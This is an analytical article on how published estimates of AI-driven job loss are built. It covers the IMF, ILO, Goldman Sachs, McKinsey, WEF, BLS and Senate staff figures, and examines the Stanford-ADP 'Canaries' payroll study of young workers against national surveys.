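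An older Metaculus question, *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), asked whether the rate would reach at least 20% for three months before 2030, and 46 forecasters gave this a 34% chance. That is hard to reconcile with the newer forecast, which gives a 25% chance of a rate above 11.7% in 2030. A brief peak is more likely than a high rate for a whole year, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The newer forecast is the better guide because its forecasters had seen another year of data and had to give a full range of outcomes rather than the probability of one extreme outcome.

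## Finding out how a published figure was produced

Few figures in the news come with as full a list of inputs as the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Five questions usually clear up what a figure means:

1. What does it count? It could be tasks, working hours, wages, jobs, people who change jobs, or employers.
2. What is it a percentage of? The total could be all jobs, white-collar jobs or only entry-level ones.
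3. By when? Some dates refer to what AI will be able to do, others to when the jobs will go.
4. Is it gross or net? A gross figure counts only the jobs lost, while a net figure subtracts the loss from the jobs gained.
5. Who made the judgements behind it, and what exactly did they judge?

The answers are worth looking for in the original document, because a single quotation can change a figure's meaning. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) estimates that about 300 million jobs worldwide are "exposed" to automation by AI, a figure the bank first published in 2023. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, cited the 2023 figure as a prediction that 300 million jobs would be lost worldwide.

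### Exposure totals

The International Monetary Fund's best-known figure is that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. It comes from Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, who started from Felten's index. Since it only ranks occupations, they needed a cut-off and chose the median occupation:

*exposed share = workers in the upper half of the ranking ÷ all workers*

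Half of all occupations therefore count as exposed by definition. The share of workers in those occupations is above half in rich countries because so many people there have office jobs. If AI were half as capable but the ranking of occupations stayed the same, the figure would still be 60%.

The IMF economists then divided the 60% according to whether AI is more likely to help workers or replace them, using a method that Tavares, Cazzaniga and Li (2023) also applied to several countries. The method takes account of the skill a job requires and its social, ethical and physical setting. For example, judges and filing clerks both work with documents, but few societies would let AI sentence people. Slides from the IMF (2024) put 27% of jobs in the group that AI is likely to help and 33% in the group where help is less likely. The 33% is the better figure to compare with a warning about job losses,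 but it is the share of people who work in certain occupations, not a forecast of how many jobs will be lost. Cazzaniga and colleagues also assume that tasks and the size of each sector stay fixed, and that AI affects everyone in an occupation in the same way, whether they are junior or senior.

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a later IMF study (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how far a figure like "33% of jobs at risk" can be from actual losses. In occupations with high exposure to AI and little scope for it to help workers, employment was 3.6% lower in US regions with more demand for new AI skills than in other regions, five years after employers began asking for those skills. The comparison can't show a loss that affected every region equally.

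The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, uses a stricter definition. In its May 2025 index, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the top group, which requires nearly all of an occupation's tasks to score highly. An earlier ILO estimate, cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, put 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries at high exposure. The share of jobs counted as "exposed" in roughly the same countries can therefore be 5.5% or 60%, depending on the definition.

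The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in late 2025, counts money instead of people. They matched the skills in each occupation with what existing AI tools can do and added up the wages that employers pay for that work:

*index = wage value of work AI tools can do ÷ all wages*

The result was 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion a year. News reports often said that AI could replace 11.7% of the workforce, although the researchers had written that the index measures technical exposure, not job losses. The index also weights work by pay, so an employee on $150,000 counts three times as much as a trainee on $50,000, which makes it a poor guide to entry-level jobs in particular.

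### How Goldman Sachs reached 15 million

Goldman Sachs also publishes a figure for displacement. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, a podcast from June 2026, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs said that AI would displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. The calculation is short:

*share displaced = productivity gain × workers displaced per point of productivity*

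Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the bank assumes that each 1% gain from technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5–0.6% over the next two years. Multiplying 15% by 0.6 gives 9% of workers, or the 15 million in the title. Using 0.5 instead gives 7.5%, or about 12.5 million, which lowers the estimate by 2.5 million workers.

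A year earlier, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put the estimate at 6–7%, within a range of 3–14%. The productivity forecast was already 15%, but the method has since changed. PYMNTS explains that the old estimate was based on the stock of unemployed workers and the new one is based on the flow of workers out of their jobs. The flow is larger because it includes people who go straight from one job to another. The rise to 9% is therefore not evidence that the outlook for workers has got worse.

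The 15 million is also a gross figure, which doesn't subtract the new jobs that Briggs expects to reabsorb all of these workers eventually. The United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million. Another 1.5 million losses a year would raise losses by about 5%, which is why he says a 5% increase in job creation would be enough to offset them. The yearly rate also explains his forecast that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point. If AI displaces 0.9% of workers each year and most find another job within a year, no more than about 0.9% are looking for work because of AI at any time. If all 15 million losses came within three years, the figure would be closer to 3%.

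On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicted job losses of less than 2–4% within five years. His figure is net, unlike the 9%. Acemoglu is the more pessimistic of the two about the total number of jobs, even though his percentage is smaller.

Goldman Sachs' estimate depends most on the assumption that AI will displace as many workers per point of productivity as earlier technologies did. Amodei's argument is that AI is different. The 9% therefore can't count as evidence against him, because it is an estimate of roughly what would happen if he were wrong.

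*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's newest note, from October 2026, keeps the displacement estimate at up to 9% but adds a further 3% drag on employment from slower hiring. The headline is based on the 9%, but the 3% may matter more to someone leaving college.

### Technical potential and employers' plans

McKinsey, the consultancy, estimates how many hours of work technology could take over. In *Agents, robots, and us*, from November 2025, it put the figure at 57% of US working hours, of which software agents could do 44 points and robots 13. In outline, its analysts break occupations into activities, list the capabilities that each activity needs, and check whether existing technology has demonstrated them:

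*technical potential = hours on activities that existing technology could do ÷ all hours*

This calculation leaves out cost, law and employers' willingness to automate, so the result is an upper limit for today's technology and has no date. In its 2023 report, McKinsey put the technical potential at 60–70% of employees' time worldwide. It estimated the timing separately, and expected half of today's work activities to be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. The Senate HELP Committee staff quoted the 60–70% figure without those dates.

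The World Economic Forum asks employers what they expect. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, more than 1,000 companies with about 14 million employees described which roles they thought would grow or shrink by 2030. The Forum applied their answers to ILO data on about 1.2 billion workers:

*jobs displaced = expected decline in each role at surveyed companies × workers in that role*

This gave 92 million jobs displaced and 170 million created, a net gain of 78 million. The result depends on treating the plans of mostly large companies as a guide to all other companies. The totals also cover every cause of change, including ageing populations and the move to green energy. AI and information processing account for about 9 million of the losses and 11 million of the gains, so attributing all 92 million losses to AI overstates its part about tenfold.

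A more frequently quoted result from the same survey is that about 40% of employers expect to cut staff where AI can automate tasks. That is a percentage of employers, so a company that plans to cut five posts out of 10,000 counts as much as one that plans to cut half its staff. The survey also covers headcount five years ahead, which depends on how much customers buy as well as on AI.

### The official projection and the chatbot's

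The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment for every occupation ten years ahead. For 2024–34, it projects that total employment will grow by 3.1%, or 5.2 million jobs. The Bureau's economists first project the labour force and the output of each industry, then work out how many workers each industry will need. They divide those workers among occupations according to current staffing patterns, which analysts adjust where they see technology changing the mix of occupations.

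The Bureau's projections depend mainly on the assumptions that technology will change jobs at about the same pace as in the past and that the economy will be near full employment in the final year. Because of the second assumption, the projections could not show mass unemployment however good AI became. They are useful for comparing occupations and for describing a future without a sharp break from the past.

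The Bureau also publishes the number of openings, which is more useful to beginners than job growth. It projects about 73,000 more accountants and auditors over the decade, but about 124,000 openings a year, because workers retire or change occupations.

The Senate staff reached a very different result by asking a chatbot. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations in O*NET. For each task, the model judged whether AI or machines could automate it within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, with core tasks counting double, and converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced:

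*jobs replaced = percentage displaced × employees in 2023, added up over all occupations*

The total was 97 million jobs, roughly 60% of US employment. The most important step is converting automation scores into job losses, and the staff give no formula for it. In effect, they treat a job's automation score as the share of its workers who will lose their jobs, with no allowance for slow adoption, customers buying more, or new work. They also don't describe having people check the model's ratings.

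The 97 million figure also includes jobs that aren't white-collar. The model accounted for robots as well as software, and the largest projected loss is among fast-food and counter workers, at 3.3 million jobs or 89% of the occupation. The staff warn that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and shows one potential future, in which companies push ahead aggressively, but the figure is usually quoted without this warning.

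The figures for two office occupations show how much the method matters. The first row comes from Frey and Osborne's 2013 study.

| Figure | Accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | 94% | 98% |
| Senate HELP Committee: jobs replaced within ten years | 64% | 76% |
| BLS: change in employment, 2024–34 | +5% | −6% |

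All three methods rank the clerks as more at risk. They disagree about almost everything else.

### Figures for entry-level jobs

Very few published estimates are specifically about entry-level workers. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs said that AI was likely to affect entry-level workers in knowledge and content jobs most, but gave no number for them. The Senate staff quote Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who predicted in June 2025 that AI would eliminate half of *all* white-collar jobs. That would be about 50 million jobs, and he offered no calculation.

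The most useful comparison by rank may be Bloomberg's, which the World Economic Forum cited in April 2025. Bloomberg estimated that AI could do 53% of market research analysts' tasks but 9% of their managers' tasks, and 67% of sales representatives' tasks but 21% of their managers'. These gaps are large and in the same direction as the result for the invented analysts scored earlier. But the estimates are about tasks rather than jobs, and the analyst category includes people with twenty years' experience.

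The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* mentions a June 2026 survey by GMAC, an association of business schools, in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI. Its wording is the closest to Amodei's claim, but the figure is again a share of employers, not of jobs. If the employers were of similar size and those that replaced roles had each replaced one entry-level role in twenty, fewer than 2% of entry-level roles would have gone.

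### Whole occupations or individual workers

The best-known dispute about such figures was over the unit of analysis. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine features in O*NET, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability above 70% as being at high risk.

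Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure for the United States at 9%. They started with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept the 70% cut-off, but used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the 2013 study, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

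An invented occupation with 1,000 workers shows why the count fell so far. If every worker is given the occupation's average risk of 75%, all 1,000 are above the cut-off. But if 300 of them do mostly routine work and have a 90% risk, while the other 700 have a risk of about 69%, the average is still 75% and only 300 are above the cut-off. When Arntz and her co-authors isolated this effect in 2017, the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9%. Most of the difference between the two famous figures is therefore unrelated to what machines can do.

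Scoring individuals can also raise the count, because an occupation whose average is below the cut-off can include workers above it, such as the junior analyst whose exposure was 70% when the average was 46%. The 9% is also out of date as a measure of AI, because it relies on the 2013 judgements about which kinds of work computers could not do.

### How earlier predictions fared

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2007 that companies could move 22–29% of US jobs offshore within a decade or two. He scored occupations by how easily someone could do the work from abroad. He called the jobs "potentially" offshorable, but many readers ignored that qualification. Massenkoff and McCrory point out in their 2026 paper on observed exposure that most of these jobs were still growing at a healthy rate a decade later. In 2019 the economist Adam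 Ozimek found that companies had often let people do such jobs from home in the United States instead. Blinder was right that the work could be done outside the office, but employers had options other than sending it abroad.

Frey and Osborne's study has a mixed record. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that between 2012 and 2019, employment across 21 countries grew by 6% in occupations at high risk and 18% in those at low risk. The study's ranking therefore helped identify which jobs would do worse, but its 47% figure did not predict how many would disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections have been less dramatic and only somewhat more useful. Massenkoff found that its past projections for occupations usually got the direction of change right but were little better than extending the previous trend.

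AI experts have not made better forecasts than economists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The United States has more radiologists now than in 2016, and Goldman Sachs lists them among the occupations least at risk.

Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong conclude that predictions of machines reducing the need for human labour have "a long history but a poor track record". That is fair for the total number of jobs, but less reassuring for people in a particular occupation, since many travel agents did lose their jobs. The track record also omits losses that nobody predicted. Jaumotte and colleagues note that people often recognised the damage from industrial robots and earlier computers only after it had happened.

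Timing may explain some of those surprises. According to Lichtenberg, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. A prediction that fails while the economy is growing may therefore only be early, and forecasters can defend it on those grounds until the next recession.

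## Testing the estimates against payroll records

Payroll records can show whether the predicted losses have begun. The most cited study of these records is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026 with data up to June. Its headline finding used to be a 16% relative decline in young workers' employment. Now it is that employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Because this figure is relative to less exposed occupations, it does not mean that 19% of entry-level jobs have been lost.

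### The companies and workers in the data

ADP runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million US employees, or about one worker in six, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only the records of full-time employees under 70 at companies with data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

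Keeping the set of companies fixed prevents ADP's gains and losses of clients from looking like changes in employment. But the set leaves out any company that opened or closed during the period. Total employment at the included companies grew by 6.3% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls, perhaps because surviving companies tend to be growing. Very few of the included companies have fewer than ten employees. If start-ups are hiring the graduates whom large companies turn away, these data would not show it.

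Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. The researchers fill the gaps with the worker's most recent recorded occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded, and they drop anyone who still has none. This choice changes the size of the estimated decline but not its direction, though the researchers describe the results as largely insensitive to it. Among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by 12% when gaps were filled from both earlier and later records, 7% when they were filled only from earlier records, and 8% when they were not filled.

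The second step therefore makes the fall look larger, and this may be due to how it fills in missing job titles. It can fill in a title missing in November 2022 from any of the next 43 months, but there is no later month to use for one missing in June 2026. This would lower the final count in every group of occupations, so comparing groups should remove part of the error.

The researchers measure exposure with the beta scores that GPT-4 produced using the 2023 halving test. They rank occupations by score and divide them into quintiles. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists, and the next includes lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers. Nurses, schoolteachers and shop assistants are in the middle quintile, and cashiers are in the second-lowest. All these occupations count as white-collar under the broad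 official definition, so the study mostly compares desk jobs with all other jobs, rather than white-collar jobs with the rest.

The matching of job titles to occupations also looks rough in places. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile, ahead of customer service representatives, which can't be right for the country as a whole. But few chief executives are in their early twenties, so this probably has little effect on the main result.

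ADP's records are confidential, so other economists can't easily rerun the analysis, but the researchers publish results by occupation. ADP also helps fund the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which supported the study.

### How the 19% is worked out

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide one by the other to get what they call the kept-pace shortfall:

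*shortfall = 1 − (exposed employment, now ÷ then) ÷ (less exposed employment, now ÷ then)*

With these figures, 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81, so the shortfall is 19%. The two exposed quintiles had about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start. For every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, the numbers are therefore roughly:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
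|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three quintiles | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

Exposed occupations have 120 fewer jobs than the 627 they would have had if they had grown by 10%. That shortfall includes 63 jobs that disappeared and 57 that employers would have added with that growth. Across all occupations, the age group has lost 20 jobs in every 1,000, or about 2%.

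The same payroll records support a loss of 2%, 11% or 19%, depending on the comparison. The 19% figure is right only if exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest, which nobody can observe.

The measure also exaggerates the shortfall when young people move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. Suppose that 20 of the 473 young people in less exposed jobs would have had exposed ones if employers had hired them. Without that move, the exposed group would have 527 workers and the less exposed group 453, and the shortfall would be about 73 jobs, or 12%. The move lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the group used for comparison. Seven of the 19 percentage points could therefore come from 2% of young workers becoming waiters or nursing assistants instead of junior analysts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that moves to less exposed occupations have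 not fully made up for the decline, but they don't adjust the 19% for those moves.

The 11% figure covers only full-time jobs at long-standing ADP clients, so it can't simply be applied to the national headcount. In a national survey, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is much smaller.

### Which workers have lost ground

There is no sign of displacement across the whole economy. Employment across all ages in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

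The researchers also compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed at each age, using companies with records going back to January 2018:

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the youngest group's figure is clearly different from zero. But in the larger set of companies that starts in 2021, the 7.4-point gap for ages 26–30 is also statistically significant, so the problem may extend to people in their late twenties.

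The age pattern is among the study's most persuasive results, because a fall in demand for what exposed occupations produce should have hurt older workers in those occupations too. But the pattern doesn't rule out other causes that mainly affect beginners.

For the youngest workers, employment growth relative to the least exposed quintile was +3.9 points in the second quintile, −1.3 in the third, −14.5 in the fourth and −17.9 in the fifth. Most of the decline comes between the third and fourth quintiles, roughly where desk jobs begin, and the small difference between the top two could be chance. Multiplying jobs by exposure and a fixed conversion rate, as the basic method does, implies that twice the exposure brings twice the loss, but these figures give little support for that.

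The decline extends beyond programmers. In the 2021 set, leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, from −19.3 to −19.0 points, and leaving out technology companies shrinks it to −16.6. Under five other exposure measures, including Felten's index and the one based on Copilot conversations, young workers' employment falls by 10–13% in the most exposed quintile. Youth employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but only about 30% of the most exposed.

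Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When states are compared by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce, it fell most, by about 19%, where use was highest. This would be expected if AI were responsible, but states with heavy Claude use probably differ from the others in many ways.

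The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also publishes monthly figures from a similar sample of about 25,000 companies in its *Canaries Dashboard*, last updated on 21 October 2026. These figures show that since November 2022, employment in the most exposed quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs. The Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations women work in, since 44% of women in the sample are in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32% of men.

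### Fewer hires and steady pay

Employment can fall because fewer people join or more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a company's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They add up hires and separations separately over twelve months and divide each total by the number of employees a year earlier.

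Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in the top exposure group than in the bottom one, whereas a wave of layoffs would have pushed separations up in the top group. The difference between the groups comes from hiring. This fits the first stage of the scenario in the 2025 Axios column, in which employers stop filling vacancies before they dismiss anyone.

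However, separations include resignations as well as layoffs. People resign less when jobs are hard to find, which could hide a rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

A general slowdown in hiring could also affect exposed occupations more, even without AI. People often enter these occupations after college, at 22 or later, while more workers in less exposed jobs started earlier. When all employers cut hiring, employment at ages 22–25 will therefore fall faster in exposed occupations. But the researchers find a similar divergence at ages 18–21 and in occupations where few workers have degrees, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

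Pay has changed much less than employment. Average pay could hide a fall in wages, because a company that stops hiring beginners is left with young employees who have been there longer and earn more. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure.

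In the model by Korinek and colleagues, far fewer jobs disappear if pay adjusts quickly. The ADP records show no sign so far that graduates are keeping their jobs by accepting lower pay. But the records cover only base pay, so they would miss a cut in bonuses, commission or shares. These extras are often a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations.

### Automation and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index to compare occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks with those in which it mostly helps people do them. For the index, Claude sorts conversations by how the user works with it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a complete task or only reports errors until the result works. It counts as augmentation, or complementary use, if the user improves a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or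 has it check work they have already done.

For each occupation, the researchers calculated the share of AI use that was automation, the share that was complementary, and the total amount of use. They then estimated how each measure was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant. Among workers aged 22–25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26–30 and less than one point above age 40. Neither complementary use nor total use had a statistically significant relationship with young workers' employment. For workers aged 41–49, one standard deviation more complementary use was associated with growth 2.4 points higher.

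Those estimates come from the Index's March 2025 release, which covers only consumer conversations. With three later releases that also include companies' API use, the automation estimate for the youngest workers is nearly the same, at −8.4 points. This is reassuring because Yin and Ogut found that switching between consumer and enterprise data could reverse the sign of an exposure estimate.

The evidence on complementary use is weaker. In the later releases, its estimated relationship with young workers' employment is slightly negative, though still not significant, so these results don't show that complementary use creates jobs for beginners. The measure is also a share of conversations, so an occupation can score high with very few of them. General maintenance workers and registered nurses are in the top group for complementary use in the March 2025 data, but their jobs may be safe mainly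 because the work is physical. However, the researchers got similar results after leaving out occupations with little Claude use.

A forecaster could reasonably conclude that automation scores are better than total exposure for predicting which entry-level jobs will shrink. But the scores can't show that automation caused the decline, because people may automate most in occupations that were already losing young workers for other reasons.

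### Codified and tacit knowledge

If the theory is right that AI replaces textbook knowledge and complements experience, occupations that rely on codified knowledge should lose young workers, and those that rely on tacit knowledge should gain experienced ones. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate each from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. They averaged the ratings by occupation and classed each occupation as high or low on each scale.

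As predicted, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

The instructions to the model defined codified knowledge partly as what people learn through education, so rating a job high on it is almost the same as saying the job needs a degree. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant, but the result for tacit knowledge still holds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experience protects workers than that AI is replacing what graduates learned at college.

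### From 13% to 19%

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline, using data up to July. In November they raised the figure to 16%, using data up to September. The study's third headline figure, from August 2026, is 19%. It was calculated differently from the first two, so the three figures do not establish a steady rise.

The 13% and 16% estimates adjust for events that affect a whole company. They compare jobs within the same company in the same month, so if a bank cuts a tenth of its staff in every occupation, the estimates don't change. The 19% estimate does not adjust for such events. The researchers say they now prefer it because it "requires no modeling choices", although it still depends on how they fill in missing titles and where they divide the quintiles.

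On the new measure, the shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it has widened by about four points in eleven months. Over the previous 32 months it widened by an average of five to six points a year. The figures are rounded, so the small difference between the two rates means little, but the gap does not appear to be widening faster as AI improves.

The dashboard's figures for the past year also show the gap growing more slowly. Among young men, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles was 4.2 points, compared with an average of 5.2 a year since November 2022. Among young women, it was only 1.8 points, down from 5.8, because employment in the least exposed jobs shrank too. These differences may fluctuate because the least exposed quintile has only about 6% of the sample's workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the declines for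 young workers in exposed occupations "not only persist, but deepen", and sees faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34. The two findings are compatible, since exposed jobs can keep disappearing while the gap grows more slowly.

Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in the commentary *Canaries Dashboard* that among workers of all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed. A month before, Richardson had reported a fall of 0.2% in the highly exposed group, but the change is too small to call a recovery.

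The within-company estimates have held up less well than the new headline figure. For the revision, the researchers improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing job titles. The table shows the estimates for 22–25-year-olds before and after the revision, relative to the least exposed quintile. They are in log points, which at this size are close to percentages.

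| Version and companies included | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, mostly larger companies | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| August 2026, same rules | −5.3 | −12.8 |
| August 2026, fewer exclusions | −6.8 | −11.3 |

Under the original rules, the estimate for the most exposed quintile has more than halved, even though the simple gap grew during the almost one year of added data. The estimate is no longer statistically significant. If there were no real difference between the groups, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about a quarter of the time. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up well, but it is hard to explain why AI would do more damage there than in the most exposed quintile. The original 13% estimate was less stable than people who cited it as settled realized.

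The within-company figure may understate AI's effect. If AI leads a company to hire fewer young people in every occupation, comparing its occupations with each other removes that effect. The simple gap includes it, but also includes whatever else happened to companies that employ many young office workers. Together, the two figures suggest that exposed jobs in this sample declined by somewhere between 5% and 19% relative to other jobs, which is a wide range for a study with millions of records.

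The timing of the declines is another reason not to attribute the whole 19% to AI. The Lab notes that in a February 2026 update, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines were probably due to other causes. The kept-pace shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes those earlier declines.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that "this work does not estimate a causal impact of AI". Their main reasons for doubt are that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern. They still think AI may be playing a meaningful part, mainly because the losses are largest for the youngest workers and in jobs where people use AI to automate work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026)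 write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

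## Checking national surveys and government records

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer and have more of their staff in exposed jobs, so a 19% shortfall among their young workers may not hold for the whole country. Researchers can check this against several public sources, though none combines a large sample with up-to-date information on both age and occupation.

| Source | What it records | Main weakness here |
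|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Work, unemployment, age and occupation in about 60,000 households a month | Few young workers in any one occupation |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | Work, age and occupation in a much larger sample | Comes out once a year, after a long delay |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires, departures and pay, from government records that link workers to employers | Industry but not occupation |
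| Unemployment-insurance claims | People who apply for benefits after losing a job | Misses most people who have never had one |

The Current Population Survey (CPS) produces the official unemployment rate, and its data come out within a few weeks of the month they cover. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22–25 in its sample each month. If employment in this group fell by 10%, the survey would find only two to five fewer of them. Estimates for a single occupation and age group often move by 20% or more from month to month, mostly by chance.

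The QWI doesn't have this problem, but it can't distinguish a law firm's paralegals from its cleaners. Unemployment insurance claims are good evidence about layoffs, but graduates who haven't found work usually can't file them. The claims show that workers in exposed occupations, who are normally less likely to become unemployed than, for example, builders, began to lose that advantage in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

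### Where the payroll records and the national survey agree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP payroll records with the American Community Survey (ACS) for 2022 to 2024. In each source, they took employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed quintile of occupations and subtracted growth in the least exposed quintile. The difference was −13.2 percentage points in the ADP records and −2.2 points in the ACS. The 95% confidence interval for the ACS figure, −5.5 to +1.1, includes zero. Limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's sample, hardly changes the result.

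The sectors differ far more than the totals suggest. This table uses the full-time ACS sample, with gaps in percentage points:

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
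| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| All sectors | 100% | 100% | −1.9 | −13.2 |

The ACS and ADP data almost match for professional, information and financial services. Most warnings about entry-level work concern this sector, which includes law, consulting, banking and software. In the ACS, young people's employment in the sector's most exposed jobs fell by 8% in two years (confidence interval roughly 4% to 12%), so the decline is not limited to ADP's clients.

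The pattern is reversed in education, health and public administration, where ACS employment of young people grew by 13% in the most exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the least exposed. Some young office workers may have taken jobs in hospitals, universities and government instead of banks and technology companies, though the data can't show individual moves.

Part of this result probably comes from the survey's weights, which scale respondents up to the whole population. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey and advises against comparing totals across years. In education, health and public administration, the number of respondents in the least exposed jobs rose by 5%, while the weighted total fell by 12%. Using respondent counts instead of weighted totals shrinks the gap in that sector from +24.5 to +11.2 points and widens the overall gap from −1.9 to −4.2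 points.

That still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. ADP's large share of professional services doesn't account for it either, since weighting ADP's five sector gaps by national employment shares reduces the overall gap only from about 13 points to 11. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that exposed jobs may have moved to employers outside their sample, and they warn against applying the size of the ADP gap to the whole economy. ADP's gap has since widened to about 20 points, but this comparison doesn't cover that later period.

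### Early-career hiring in government records

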